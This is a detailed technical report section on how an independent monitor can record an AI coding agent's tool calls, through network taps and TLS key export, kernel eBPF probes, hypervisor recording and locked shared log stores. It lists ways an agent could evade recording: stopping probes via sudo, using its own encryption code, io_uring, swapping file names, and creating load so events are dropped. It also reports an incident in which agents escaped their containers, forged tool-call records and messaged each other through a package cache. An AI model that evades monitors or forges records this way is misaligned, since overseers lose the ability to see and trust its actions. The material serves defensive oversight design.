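The recorder has $g^a$ and $g^b$, but no one knows a practical way to compute $g^{ab}$ from them on today's computers without $a$ or $b$. Neither secret crosses the network, and each side normally discards its own. The server's long-term key proves its identity but does not contribute to $g^{ab}$, so a monitor with that key could impersonate the server to a new client but could not read the recording. Because of this property, called *forward secrecy*, someone who steals the server's key later cannot read past conversations.

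An operator could configure its own systems to keep using RSA key exchange under TLS 1.2, but this is unlikely to work for long. In July 2026 the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, deprecated the method for TLS 1.2 also. The coding agent's operator also cannot control which methods the ticket company's server accepts.

A recording that the monitor can't decrypt still shows which addresses communicated, when, and roughly how much data they exchanged. TLS does not hide the length of the data unless an endpoint adds padding. The client's first message often contains the server's name too, although a newer extension can encrypt it. The server's certificate is no longer readable, because TLS 1.3 encrypts everything in the handshake after the server's first reply.

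### Exporting session keys

If the long-term key doesn't help, the monitor can get the session keys from one end of the connection. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2025) tested this with commercial products in a project for NIST. A small program on the server captured each session key as the server negotiated it, and sent it to a decryptor over a protected network. Port mirroring supplied the encrypted packets. The decryptor matched keys to packets using the *client random*, a random value that the client sends unencrypted at the start of each connection.

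The method works for any version of TLS, and the decryptor can use the keys immediately or fetch them from a store later. But every connection adds a key to the store, so a busy service accumulates many.

A common file format for such keys already exists. Thomson, Rosomakho and Tschofenig (2026), in *The SSLKEYLOGFILE Format for TLS*, describe a text file in which each line contains a label, the client random and one secret. For a TLS 1.3 connection, the two important lines look like this, with the long values shortened:

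```text
CLIENT_TRAFFIC_SECRET_0 cf34899b... e9ca165b...
SERVER_TRAFFIC_SECRET_0 cf34899b... 4f93c61a...
```

The first secret decrypts what the client sent, and the second decrypts what the server sent. A monitor with only the first secret could read the ticket request but not the result.

Thomson and colleagues say that nobody should use this format in a production system. They intend it for debugging, where TLS protects only test data. Their main concern is that anyone who obtains the file can read the connections and alter data on any still open, because the same keys encrypt and decrypt. A monitor that receives keys while a connection is open can therefore alter data it only needs to read. The endpoint could prevent this by withholding the keys until the connection closes, but that would delay the record.

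NIST says that its system maintains forward secrecy when it exports session keys, while Thomson and colleagues say that forward secrecy does not hold once someone records the keys. The two statements seem to concern different thefts. Someone who steals only the server's long-term key still can't read old recordings, but someone who steals the recordings and the stored session keys can read them in full. The monitor therefore has to protect the key store at least as carefully as the calls themselves. Deleting old keys limits the damage from a theft, but it also prevents investigators from reading the old recordings.

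NIST's test also assumed that the organisation doing the monitoring runs the server. But the coding agent's operator runs only the client, and another company runs the ticket server, so the keys have to come from that company or from the agent's own machine. An agent that controls its own machine may be able to stop that machine from exporting the keys.

However, the agent would find it hard to falsify the record this way. The monitor already has the encrypted packets, and a wrong key would normally make decryption fail instead of producing a different, believable call. The monitor couldn't read that connection, which would at least be a reason to investigate.

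### Supplying the server with a known key

NIST also tested a method that needs far fewer keys. A central system generates a Diffie–Hellman key pair and gives it to both the server and the decryptor. The server uses this pair for every connection during a fixed period, instead of picking a new secret each time. The decryptor therefore knows $b$ in the notation above, so it can take $g^a$ from the recorded handshake, compute $g^{ab}$ and derive the session keys.

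One key pair can therefore decrypt every connection to that server during the period, which makes a theft more serious. For later analysis, NIST reduces this risk by keeping the pair in the central system. The analyst sends details of one handshake and receives the session keys for that connection only. NIST notes that the TLS 1.3 standard discourages reusing a key share across internet connections, because an observer could use the repetition to track an endpoint. The method therefore suits traffic inside one organisation's data centre better than the ticket call.

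### Copying after decryption at a gateway

A monitor can avoid handling keys if something in the path already decrypts the traffic. Many services sit behind a gateway that ends the encrypted connection and passes the request on. The gateway can send a copy of the request to the monitor without waiting for an answer, which keeps the monitor out of the path even though the gateway is in it.

If no such gateway exists, the operator can add one. NIST tested devices that keep one TLS connection with the client and another with the server, and copy the decrypted data passing between them. In those tests, the devices held the server's certificate and private key. An operator has no right to the ticket company's private key, so for outgoing calls its device would present a substitute certificate, which the agent's machine would have to accept. Some programs refuse such certificates, so their calls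 would fail.

Besides the usual drawbacks of a component in the path, this arrangement gives the monitor only the gateway's version of the call. With the encrypted packets and session keys, a monitor can check that the text it reads is what crossed the network. In some clouds, a similar question arises about the *packet broker*, a product that filters and distributes mirrored traffic. AWS notes that a broker may also decrypt the traffic and remove duplicates before delivery.

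Each arrangement asks the monitor to trust a different party:

| Source of the readable text | What the monitor has to trust | What an intruder could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Session keys from the server | The server's owner exports the key for every connection | The contents of those connections, and the ability to alter any that are still open |
| Session keys from the agent's machine | The operator and the agent leave the export running | The same |
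| A known key pair on the server | The server uses the supplied pair for every connection | The contents of every connection to that server during the period |
| A copy from a gateway | The gateway copies every message, unchanged | Everything that passes through the gateway while the intruder controls it |

The monitor could also read the unencrypted text inside the encryption library on the agent's machine, but that requires a recorder on the host. All of these methods give the monitor passwords and private data along with the tool calls. Where that is unacceptable, a tap could send out only hashes of the traffic, but then the monitor could not read the calls.

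### The three calls on the network

Without decryption keys, a recorder outside the coding agent's machine would have copies of encrypted connections to the model provider, the package registry and the ticket server. The registry connection would show that the machine had downloaded something of a certain size. But packets do not contain the name of the program that sent them, so the recording would not show whether `run_tests.sh`, the harness or an unrelated program had started the download.

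The local file read and the start of the test script produce no packets of their own. If another program on the machine had read `settings.toml` and done nothing else, the network record would be the same.

With keys for the connection to the ticket server, the monitor could read the full request and result for one of the three calls. It could read the requests and reported results of all three if it had keys for the connection to the model provider. If the harness resends the whole conversation each time, as Codex normally does, a result with a gap from lost packets in one prompt may be intact in the next.

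This second set of keys is probably the most useful for recording calls, but no one can confirm from network traffic that the text of `settings.toml` in the prompt matches the file on the disk.

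## How can tool calls be recorded from the machine the agent runs on?

Before the coding agent's harness can read `settings.toml`, it must open the file with a *system call*, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system). Programs also need system calls to start other programs or connect to other machines. A recorder that copies system calls can therefore capture local actions that never reach the network. A recorder on the agent's machine can also copy messages before the harness encrypts them, so it needs no session keys.

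A system call is a much smaller step than a tool call. An agent could start a build of the Linux kernel with a single tool call, and Sekar, Kimm and Aich (2024), in *eAudit*, counted about 27 million system calls during a kernel build. The recorder has to keep up with all of these and then work out which tool call they belong to.

### Probes in the kernel

On Linux, the usual way to copy system calls is eBPF. A developer writes a short program, called a *probe*, and attaches it to a hook, a point in the code where the kernel can run it. Before running the probe, the kernel checks that it will finish and won't access memory it shouldn't. The probe then runs whenever execution reaches the hook, copies some data and lets the original operation continue.

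| Hook | Where the probe runs | Use in recording an agent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracepoint | At fixed points chosen by the kernel's developers | New processes and program starts | Covers only those points |
| Kprobe | At the start or end of almost any kernel function | Opened files and network connections | The functions can change between kernel versions |
| Uprobe | At a function in an ordinary program or library | Text entering or leaving the encryption library | The recorder has to find the right copy of the library |
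| LSM hook | At the kernel's own security checks | Actions that the kernel allowed | One check can correspond to several system calls |

*A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance* (Houssel, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a record of a system call can be wrong. One is that the kernel may refuse the call after the probe has copied it, so a recorder that records each call only at its start will list actions that never happened.

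The program may also change the call while the kernel is processing it. A program usually gives the kernel the memory address of a file name, not the name itself. The probe reads the name at that address, and then the kernel reads it again. If another part of the program replaces the name between the two reads, the probe records the name of a harmless file while the kernel opens a different one. In Linux 6.14, 282 of 407 system calls take at least one such address.

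LSM hooks resist this trick because they run after the kernel has made its own copy of the name. In a test by the team that created 50,000 files, an LSM probe also added less CPU time (7.3%) than kprobes that captured the same information (13.0%). But Sekar and colleagues avoided LSM hooks because using them on Ubuntu required a rebuilt kernel, which many operators won't accept.

### AgentSight step by step

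AgentSight combines uprobes, kprobes and a tracepoint. Zheng and colleagues describe the following process:

1. *Copy the messages.* Uprobes on `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, copy text just before encryption and just after decryption. This captures the prompts and the model's replies, including its tool calls.
2. *Copy the system events.* A tracepoint reports each program that starts. Kprobes report selected system calls, such as `openat2`, which opens a file, and `connect`, which opens a network connection.
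3. *Filter by process tree.* The probes keep track of which process started which, and discard events that do not come from the agent or its descendants.
4. *Send the events to the recorder.* The probes put events in a *ring buffer*, a fixed area of memory. A separate program, outside the kernel, reads them and frees the space.
5. *Join events to model output.* This program uses three clues: whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds after a reply, and whether a file name, web address or command in the reply matches the event's arguments.

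A second language model then assesses the joined record for signs of attack.

The first step depends on finding the encryption library. Claude Code and programs built on Node.js contain their own copies, so a probe on the system's copy captures nothing from them. According to Zheng and colleagues' current documentation, AgentSight finds these copies automatically when it starts the agent. It cannot do this for Cursor, so it reads the session files that Cursor saves. It can also use agents' session files on macOS and Windows. These files provide a less independent record because the agent's own software wrote them.

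#### The evaluation

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with the recorder and three times without. The slowdown was 3.4% for understanding a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a repository, an average of 2.9%. They do not report how much the runs varied. The slowdown for writing code was only 1.1 seconds, and slightly slower replies from the model could have caused all of it.

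They also tested the recorder on the prompt-injection attack described earlier and on a team of six agents, whose work produced 3,153 events even after merging. These case studies show that AgentSight can assemble a useful account of an agent's work, but not how complete or accurate the account is. The researchers did not measure what share of events the recorder lost or how often it joined an event to the wrong model reply, which can happen when several agents receive replies within the same time window.

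### Which tool call caused an event?

The kernel can report that a process opened a file, but not which tool call asked for it. Zheng and colleagues write that their three clues together definitively establish causes, which seems too strong for a method based on timing and matching text. In the running example, each event depends on different clues:

- **File read.** The harness opens `settings.toml` itself, but the same process also opens its own configuration and other files. Process ancestry can't separate these, so the recorder relies on the file name and the short delay after the model's reply.
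- **Test run.** The harness starts a new process whose command matches the one in the reply, which makes this the easiest call to identify.
- **Package download.** The download may start several seconds after the reply, outside the time window, and the registry's address may appear nowhere in the reply. But the process that downloads the package descends from `run_tests.sh`, so its ancestry links it to the test run.
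- **Ticket.** If the harness uses an encryption library that the recorder has probed, the recorder can copy the full MCP request and result. The kernel may show no new connection at that moment, because the harness may reuse one it opened earlier.

A host recorder that captures both kinds of event can cover all three calls and the download, which is more than any network recorder can cover. It can also show that the harness opened `settings.toml`. To confirm that the prompt contains the file's actual text, the recorder would also have to copy the data that the kernel returned.

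#### Labels that travel with files

Tracking processes by ancestry misses work that the agent leaves for another program to do later. For example, the agent might schedule a program with cron, the Linux service that runs programs at set times. When cron starts the program, the new process descends from cron, not from the agent, so AgentSight's filter discards its events.

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling processes and files. When the agent sends a new, independent prompt to the model, the recorder labels the part of the program that sent it. Processes started by that part inherit the label. When a labelled process writes a file, the file receives the label too, as does any process that later opens the file. Network connections can also pass labels on.

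In one test, a cron job gave an attacker remote control of the machine, and AgentLoupe linked the later shell and its connection to the original request. In a second test, one session wrote a malicious instruction into `AGENTS.md`, a file of standing instructions for agents, and a later session read it and ran the command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file.

The team also measured the overhead of both tools on its own machine, taking the average of five runs. The tasks were similar to those in the AgentSight paper but not identical:

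| Task | AgentSight, Zheng and colleagues | AgentSight, Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe without label tracking | AgentLoupe with label tracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

A recorder cannot make compilation faster, so the −0.1% roughly indicates the random variation in these figures. The 7.7% for compilation with labels is probably a real slowdown, since compilers open and write many files.

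Labels can also spread too far. If a labelled process writes to a shared file, every program that later reads the file may appear to be acting for the agent. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label for each independent prompt and storing a link to the old one. But Bao and colleagues have not measured how often labels spread wrongly or fail to spread. A label can also cover more than one tool call. In the cron test, five exchanges with the model shared one label, so a monitor would still have to match events to the individual calls.

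Agent-Warden tracks files in a similar way but does not record prompts. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran a prepared sequence of actions in which an unrelated program read a file that the agent's script had written and renamed. They tested two versions of the recorder on two types of processor, with 30 runs per combination, and reconstructed the expected chain in all 120 runs. The recorder added 0.2% to 3.5% overhead in a separate stress test. Because the team knew the sequence in advance, the test shows that the recorder gives repeatable results, but not that it would link a real agent's events correctly. One version keeps its file labels in the kernel's memory, so a reboot erases them, and the recorder could not link a job that runs afterwards to the agent.

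### Events lost under load

All these links depend on the recorder receiving the events. The probes add events to a buffer and another program removes them. If the probes add events faster than the program removes them for long enough, the buffer fills and the recorder loses events. A larger buffer only delays this. *WOOTdroid* (2026), a study of tracing on Android, points out that some tracing systems overwrite old events without warning, and that one missing `connect` event can break the link between a download and its destination. In the running example, losing the event that recorded the package manager starting could leave the download with no known parent.

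Sekar and colleagues measured such losses with programs that make a known number of system calls. The results below come from a test that imitates the file activity of a mail server:

| Collector | Events lost | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|
| auditd, the standard Linux audit service | None | One process; the test ran about 8 times slower |
| CamFlow | About 66% | One process, in a virtual machine |
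| ProvBPF | About 98% | One process, in a virtual machine |
| sysdig | About 60% | Newer 12-core machine |
| Tracee and Tetragon | About 90% | Newer 12-core machine |
| eAudit | None | Newer 12-core machine |

In its worst test, sysdig lost more than 95% of events. eAudit, a collector built by the researchers who ran the tests, lost none in any of them, even at about 17 million system calls per second.

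The difference comes largely from how eAudit uses the buffer. On the 12-core machine, adding a message to the buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the program that reads it took about 2.9. A collector that does both for every event can handle at most

$$\frac{1}{0.8\,\mu\text{s} + 2.9\,\mu\text{s}} \approx 270{,}000 \text{ events per second,}$$

while a busy 12-core machine can make millions of system calls in that time. eAudit combines 100 events into each message and wakes the reader once every eight messages. The cost per event then falls to

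$$\frac{0.8}{100} + \frac{2.9}{800} \approx 0.012\,\mu\text{s}.$$

eAudit's records are also small, partly because it encodes them compactly. They average 17 bytes, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for auditd. None of the three tools stores the data that a program reads or writes, so they could record that the harness read `settings.toml` but not what the file contained.

Houssel and colleagues tested eAudit independently and also found no losses. But they found losses of 91% to 99% with SPADE, which gets its events from auditd, while Sekar and colleagues found none with auditd itself. Both results can be right, because Sekar's team tried every relevant setting, Houssel's team kept the defaults, and SPADE does extra work to build a graph of the events. *Ellipsis* (2022) explains that the Linux audit buffer can overflow when system calls arrive faster than the audit service can process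 them. A claim of "no losses" therefore applies only to the configuration and load tested. *Kellect* (2022) reports that a Windows collector also lost events under load.

These tests are harsher than most agent sessions, because an agent spends much of its time waiting for the model. In the kernel build, which is closer to a coding agent's work, sysdig lost almost no events, but Tracee and Tetragon still lost a substantial number. AgentSight's process filter removes events from other programs, but it wouldn't help if the agent itself started a heavy build. Sekar and colleagues warn that an attacker could deliberately create a heavy load and act while the collector is losing events.

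### Is the boundary tamper-proof?

Zheng and colleagues argue that the kernel and the network are "tamper-proof boundaries" because an agent has to cross them to do anything. For this to be true, the agent must, above all, have no administrator rights. AgentSight's probes run as root, while the agent normally runs as an ordinary user who cannot stop them. But AgentSight can also start its probes from an account that can use `sudo`, the command for acting as root, without a password. If the agent runs under the same account, it can use `sudo` to stop the recorder. The agents in the July intrusion had root access to the sandbox, so they could have disabled a recorder like this.

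The recorder's files need protection too. By default, AgentSight saves a recording in the current directory, which may be the agent's working directory. On Linux, a user who can write to a directory can usually delete files in it, even files owned by root. Sending the records to another machine still leaves those in memory exposed.

Sekar and colleagues measured how many records were waiting in memory, where an attacker could erase them. In single-core tests, sysdig had an average of about 35,000 records waiting, which represents at least 35 milliseconds of processing. eAudit had an average of 426, which represents less than 1 millisecond. eAudit immediately sends the most important events, such as program starts and changes of user, so on average fewer than four of those were waiting.

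The kernel must also be intact. Cui and colleagues state that their system relies on the kernel, the eBPF software and the program that loads the probes. An agent that exploits a flaw in the kernel could disable the probes or give them false data. Some audit systems try to protect their logs even then, but Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues found that these systems record too slowly to capture the vast majority of attack events (*Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, 2023).

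Even an agent without root access on an intact kernel can avoid some probes:

- It can write a program with its own encryption code. The probes on OpenSSL will then capture no text, although the kernel can still report the connection.
- It can use io_uring, a Linux feature that carries out file operations without the usual read and write calls. Cui and colleagues list this, and files that a program maps directly into its memory, among the operations that Agent-Warden misses.
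- It can replace a file name after the probe has copied it. Kprobes on system calls, which AgentSight uses, are vulnerable to this.

"Tamper-resistant" would be a fairer description, but only against tampering by the agent. An operator with root access to the machine can stop the recorder, change its filter or edit its files.

### Recording from outside a virtual machine

If the agent runs in a virtual machine, the recorder can run in the *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines on a physical machine. The agent then can't stop the recorder without breaking out of the virtual machine, even if it has root access inside it. *RealmEye* (2026) traces this approach to a 2003 proposal by Garfinkel and Rosenblum to inspect a virtual machine's memory and processor state from outside.

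The hypervisor can access the whole machine, but only as raw bytes. To list the open files, the recorder needs the location and format of the list in that version of the kernel. Tool calls are even harder to identify this way, because the recorder first has to reconstruct the system events. *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) notes that observing from outside yields less information than observing from inside. Tools that take snapshots at fixed intervals can miss a process that starts and ends between two snapshots. Intercepting memory accesses as they happen avoids this but adds overhead, according to *A Low-overhead Kernel Object Monitoring Approach for Virtual Machine Introspection* (2019).

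The approach also requires a hypervisor that can read the virtual machine's memory. *Confidential* virtual machines use hardware to prevent this, so customers don't have to trust the cloud provider with their data. *RealmEye* describes one workaround, in which a small monitor runs inside the virtual machine at a privilege level that the machine's own kernel can't access.

*Tracekit Box* (2026) records only the requests that leave the virtual machine, and these records are much easier to interpret. The machine has no network card, so every request must pass through a controlled exit on the host. The exit is in the data path because it allows or blocks each request as well as recording it. In the running example, it would record the package download and the ticket request outside the agent's reach. Opening `settings.toml` and starting `run_tests.sh` happen inside the machine, so the host would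 have no direct record of either.

The developers plan to add a sensor inside the virtual machine and compare its records with those from the exits. An agent with root access could still tamper with the sensor. But if the exit recorded a download and the sensor recorded no process that could have made it, the monitor would detect that the sensor's record was incomplete.

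## How can several parties send their records to a destination the monitor shares?

Each party that handles a tool call can write a record of it and send that record to a *shared destination*, a log store or queue that the monitor can read. The monitor then doesn't need a tap or kernel probe to capture the calls itself, and the records arrive decrypted and sorted into fields. But it has to rely on what each party writes, so it matters who the parties are and what they can do to the store afterwards.

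### Three accounts of one ticket

Three parties can write about the ticket that the coding agent creates:

- The harness can record the model's request, its `call_id` and the result that went back to the model. This is the operator's own account of its agent.
- The MCP server can record the request it received, the login that came with it and the reply it sent. This account comes from the company that runs the server. That company cannot tell whether the model asked for the ticket or a script on the agent's machine sent the request with the same login.
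- The issue tracker behind the MCP server can record in its audit log that an account created ticket T-481 at a certain time. This account is the closest to the effect. But if the MCP server uses one login of its own for all its customers, the tracker's log will name the server and not the agent.

For the file read and the test run, the monitor has only the harness's account, because no other company took part in those calls.

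The writers normally send their records in the background, which keeps the store out of the data path. The code documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, includes the rule that telemetry must never cause a tool call to fail.

### OpenTelemetry's format for tool calls

The monitor's work is easier if all the writers use one format, and OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI are the most developed candidate. They describe work as *spans*. A span is a record of one operation, with a start, an end and a status. Spans that belong to the same job share a trace identifier, and each can name the span that started it. With default settings, the harness's span for the ticket call would look roughly like this:

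```json
{ "name": "execute_tool create_ticket",
  "trace_id": "8c1f4e0b97d24a6fb35e1d7c60a902d7",
  "span_id": "51ab03c7d8f29e04",
  "start": "2026-10-07T09:12:32.118Z",
  "end": "2026-10-07T09:12:32.530Z",
  "attributes": {
    "gen_ai.operation.name": "execute_tool",
    "gen_ai.tool.name": "create_ticket",
    "gen_ai.tool.call.id": "call_c3" } }
```

The ticket's title and number are missing. OpenTelemetry has fields for a call's arguments and result, but the operator has to opt in to both because they may contain sensitive information. OpenTelemetry recommends including the call identifier but doesn't require it. The result field is meant only for calls that succeed, so the record of a failed call may contain an error code but none of the text the model received.

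An operator that wants to keep the contents can put them on the span, or store them elsewhere and put a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with large or sensitive contents because it allows different access rules. For example, a monitor could read every span but need special permission to open the contents. However, OpenTelemetry has not yet settled how a span should refer to stored contents, and a span whose reference can't be followed is little better than the default.

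The conventions are also still changing. In June 2026 the project moved them to their own repository, which had no official release as of 21 August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*). Earlier changes include a new name for the model provider field in version 1.37 and the addition of conventions for MCP in version 1.39 (Greptime, 2026). OpenTelemetry says existing software that uses version 1.36 or earlier should not switch by default, so one store can contain both old and new field names. A monitor that searches only for the new names will miss records that use the old ones.

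### Recording from inside the agent framework

Most developers do not write spans by hand. They attach a library that detects tool calls at points where the agent framework exposes them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, built a system of this kind, called A2E, to compare nine agent frameworks on 23 benchmarks. Its recorder works in three steps:

1. An adapter for the particular framework detects an activity, such as the start of a tool call.
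2. A common vocabulary classifies the activity as an agent, a chain of steps, a model call, a tool or a skill.
3. The recorder creates a span with the activity's start, end and outcome, and a link to the operation that started it.

A2E sends the spans to a central server during the run. Wang and colleagues prefer this to the proxies that some evaluation systems place between the harness and the model, because a proxy may change the model's generation settings.

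A library like this can record only what the framework exposes, so it would miss the package download inside `run_tests.sh`. OpenTelemetry also asks developers to add spans by hand for tools the automatic library does not cover, and a tool they forget produces neither a span nor an error. The library runs on the agent's side, so it can be switched off by the harness or by an agent that takes control of the harness. This hardly matters for A2E, which is meant to measure performance.

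A2E's evaluators read the traces from the central server and write their scores back to it, which is convenient for benchmarks. But an independent monitor should store its conclusions elsewhere, so that it never needs write access to the evidence.

### Permissions on the shared store

Each writer should be able to add its own records and do nothing else. One way to arrange this is:

1. *Put the store in a separate account.* Neither the agent nor the operator should administer it.
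2. *Give every writer its own credential and folder.* The store can then tell who sent a record from the credential. If all writers shared one, the harness could file a record under the tracker's name.
3. *Let writers add records, but not read, change or delete them.* In many file stores, saving a file under a name already in use replaces the old file, so permission to write is also permission to destroy. The store should refuse such names or keep every earlier version.
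4. *Set a retention lock.* This prevents anyone from deleting a record before a fixed date.
5. *Let the monitor read but not write.* An intruder who steals the monitor's credential could then copy the records but not alter them.
6. *Test the result.* Someone should use each credential to try what it is supposed to forbid, such as overwriting an old record or opening another writer's folder.

If agents can both write to and read a log, they may also use it to send each other messages. In the July incident, about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through a shared package cache, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

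The lock has to last longer than it takes to discover a problem. In the July incident, the misuse of OpenAI's package server went back to April. A 60-day lock on the April records would have expired before anyone started looking for them. But a long lock also prevents anyone from deleting a password that was recorded by mistake.

Locks also differ in strength. S3, Amazon's file storage service, offers a mode in which users with a special permission can remove the lock, and a stricter mode in which not even the account's most privileged user can. Even the stricter mode does not protect the records if someone closes the account.

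#### An administrator on both sides

Separate accounts achieve little if the same person controls both. If the operator's staff sign in to the log account through the company's own single sign-on system, whoever administers that system can give themselves access to the store, whatever its permissions are. If the operator holds the encryption key to the log files, it can disable the key and make the files unreadable without deleting them. The monitor therefore needs to control the account, the sign-in and the key.

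### AWS CloudTrail as a worked case

CloudTrail is AWS's audit log of requests to its own services. The coding agent's three calls include no such request, so suppose it makes a fourth call that uploads the test report to a *bucket*, a storage container in S3. CloudTrail's record of the upload reaches the monitor as follows.

1. *S3 receives the upload.* AWS says that CloudTrail records requests from any client, for most of its services. The record doesn't depend on software on the agent's machine, so it makes no difference whether the harness sent the request or a script did.
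2. *CloudTrail checks the settings.* A *trail* is a configuration that selects events and delivers them to a bucket. AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events* explains that trails record management events by default, such as changes to the configuration of a service. Creating a bucket is a management event, but uploading a file to it is a data event, which the owner of the trail has to switch on. With the default settings, the monitor would receive no record of the upload.
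3. *CloudTrail delivers a log file.* This typically happens about five minutes after the request, according to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, which adds that AWS does not guarantee the time. If the bucket is unreachable, CloudTrail keeps trying for 30 days.
4. *CloudTrail delivers a digest file.* Every hour it lists the log files of the past hour with a hash of each and signs the list, as AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes. Each digest also contains the signature of the one before it, so a missing digest breaks the sequence.

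The five-minute delay is acceptable for an investigation but too long for stopping an agent. Tracebit, a security vendor, notes that AWS quoted 15 minutes until March 2023.

One request can also lead to several entries. If an agent asks AWS to create a group of resources from a template, AWS makes further requests on the agent's behalf, and CloudTrail records those too. A field in each entry identifies the AWS service that made the request, so the monitor can separate these from requests the agent sent directly.

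#### Who owns the trail and the bucket

The operator's power over the record depends on which account holds each part:

| Trail | Bucket | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's account | Operator's account | Stop the trail, and delete old files unless a lock protects them |
| Operator's account | Monitor's account, with a lock | Stop the trail or select fewer events, but not delete delivered files |
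| An organisation that the monitor manages | Monitor's account, with a lock | See the trail, but not change or delete it |

The last arrangement uses an *organisation trail*, which covers every account in an AWS organisation. AWS does not let member accounts alter the trail, and by default they cannot read its log files. But the monitor would have to manage the organisation that contains the operator's account. This would give the monitor far more power over the operator than it needs to keep a record, and few operators would accept that from an outside body.

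The middle arrangement is easier to accept. The operator can still stop new records, but not secretly. CloudTrail treats changes to its own logging as management events, and AWS keeps an unalterable history of the last 90 days of those events, which changes to the trail do not affect. A monitor with permission to read that history could find when the operator switched the trail off. It could not find the upload there, because the history contains no data events.

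#### What the digest files can confirm

AWS produces the digests, so it is very hard for the operator to forge them. AWS's checking tool uses them to detect whether someone has changed or deleted a log file or a digest. But according to AWS, the tool checks only log files that a digest lists. Someone with permission to write to the bucket could add an invented log file, and the tool would ignore it. The monitor should therefore reject any file that no digest lists, and wait for the next hourly digest before treating the most recent files as verified.

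The digests are also optional. According to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*, the web console turns them on for new trails, and the command-line tool has a separate option for them. An operator that creates trails with a script should check that the script includes that option.

A valid set of digests proves only that the delivered files are unchanged. If the trail's settings excluded the upload, the files would contain no record of it, but every signature would still be correct.

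### Queues with several independent readers

A store of files suits an investigation, but a monitor that must act quickly needs records as they arrive, which a *queue* provides. Some queues give each record to one reader and then delete it, so the operator and the monitor would each receive only part of the log. To share the full log, they need a queue that keeps numbered records for a fixed time, whether or not they have been read, and lets each reader keep its own place. The operator's dashboard might be at record 9,000 while the monitor, after an outage, resumes at 6,200.

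With a queue, each party delivers its records directly, and the operator and the monitor read the same records. More commonly, the operator collects everything in its own log system and forwards a copy to the monitor. The monitor then receives only what is left after the operator's system has filtered the records. If the forwarding breaks, the monitor receives nothing while the operator's own screens look normal. The operator could also edit the account from the tracker's company before forwarding it, even though the company wrote it independently.

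CloudTrail allows a similar choice. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* describes several trails in one account, each with its own bucket and selection of events. A monitor with its own trail does not depend on the operator's copy, but AWS delivers only one copy of the management events free and charges for additional copies.

A queue keeps records for a limited time and may also limit their total size, so it cannot replace the locked store. If a queue holds 50 GB and receives 1 MB of records per second, the monitor has almost 14 hours to read a record before the queue deletes it. If an agent's activity raises the rate to 50 MB per second, the monitor has less than 17 minutes. The locked store should therefore also read from the queue and copy every record as soon as it arrives.

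### How records are lost or shortened before delivery

Permissions protect a record only after it reaches the store. Before then, several ordinary features of logging software can change the record or stop it from getting there.

To save money, an operator may sample its traces, keeping only a fraction of them. If the harness, the MCP server and the tracker each kept 10% of their records, chosen independently, all three records would survive for only one call in 1,000. An operator can avoid this by keeping every `execute_tool` span and sampling the rest. The software can do this if the operation's name is available when it decides whether to keep a span, as OpenTelemetry recommends.

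The library in the harness collects spans in a memory buffer and sends them in batches. Suppose the buffer holds 2,048 spans, the agent's work produces 20 per second, and the store becomes unreachable. The buffer fills after about 102 seconds, and the library discards spans from then on. A harness crash loses everything in the buffer, including the calls just before the crash, which an investigator would probably want most. CloudTrail can tolerate a much longer outage because it retries delivery for 30 days.

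The output of a test run can exceed the store's size limit for one record. The store may then reject the record, and some software discards the whole batch that contained it. The library can avoid this by shortening the text before sending it. OpenTelemetry allows this and suggests preserving the JSON structure, which keeps the record readable but also makes it look complete. A field with the original length would show that text is missing.

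An operator can install a small program that examines messages before the library records them, for example to redact passwords. OpenTelemetry lets this program modify the messages, and the library should then record the modified version. The monitor cannot tell from that version what the program removed. If the program replaced each password with a marker and a hash made with a secret key, the monitor could at least tell when two calls contained the same password.

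Each writer controls all of these settings, so the monitor needs a list of them from every writer and notice of any change. Otherwise, if records are missing because nobody switched on an event type, the monitor could wrongly conclude that the agent did nothing.

### False records from a genuine writer

The permissions also cannot stop an authorised writer from sending a false record. Some of the agents in the July incident found a way to break out of their containers and replace part of the system that executed their tool calls. An agent could then appear to make one call while a different one ran. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one, the agent seemed to run a command that prints "REAL" and then waits, but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST" and the command returned immediately.

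METR found only small tests of the technique, but its reviewers could not rule out that they had missed better forgeries. The reviewers also relied heavily on AI agents to search the transcripts.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that no manipulation it observed had changed the logs its monitors read. OpenAI may have meant changes to existing logs. METR did not detect a successful change of that sort either. A forged call requires no such change, because the recorder receives false information and stores it as received. A retention lock would then preserve the forgery along with the other records.

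But the lock would also preserve the records delivered before the forgery. METR notes that agents had to take steps to set it up, and that those steps were visible in the transcript. An agent that takes over a harness can add false records and withhold new ones, but it can't remove those already delivered.

### Joining the accounts of the ticket call

A forged record is easier to detect if another party has written about the same call, but the monitor first has to find the matching entries. The trace identifier can link them if the harness puts it in the request, in the `_meta` field that Model Context Protocol names `traceparent`. For the ticket, the field would look like this:

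```json
"_meta": {
  "traceparent":
    "00-8c1f4e0b97d24a6fb35e1d7c60a902d7-51ab03c7d8f29e04-01" }
```

The four parts are a version number, the trace identifier, the identifier of the harness's span and a flag. The MCP server uses the trace identifier for its own span and records the harness's span as the parent. However, Langfuse, which makes tracing software, explains that an MCP client and server produce separate traces by default and that developers have to link them.

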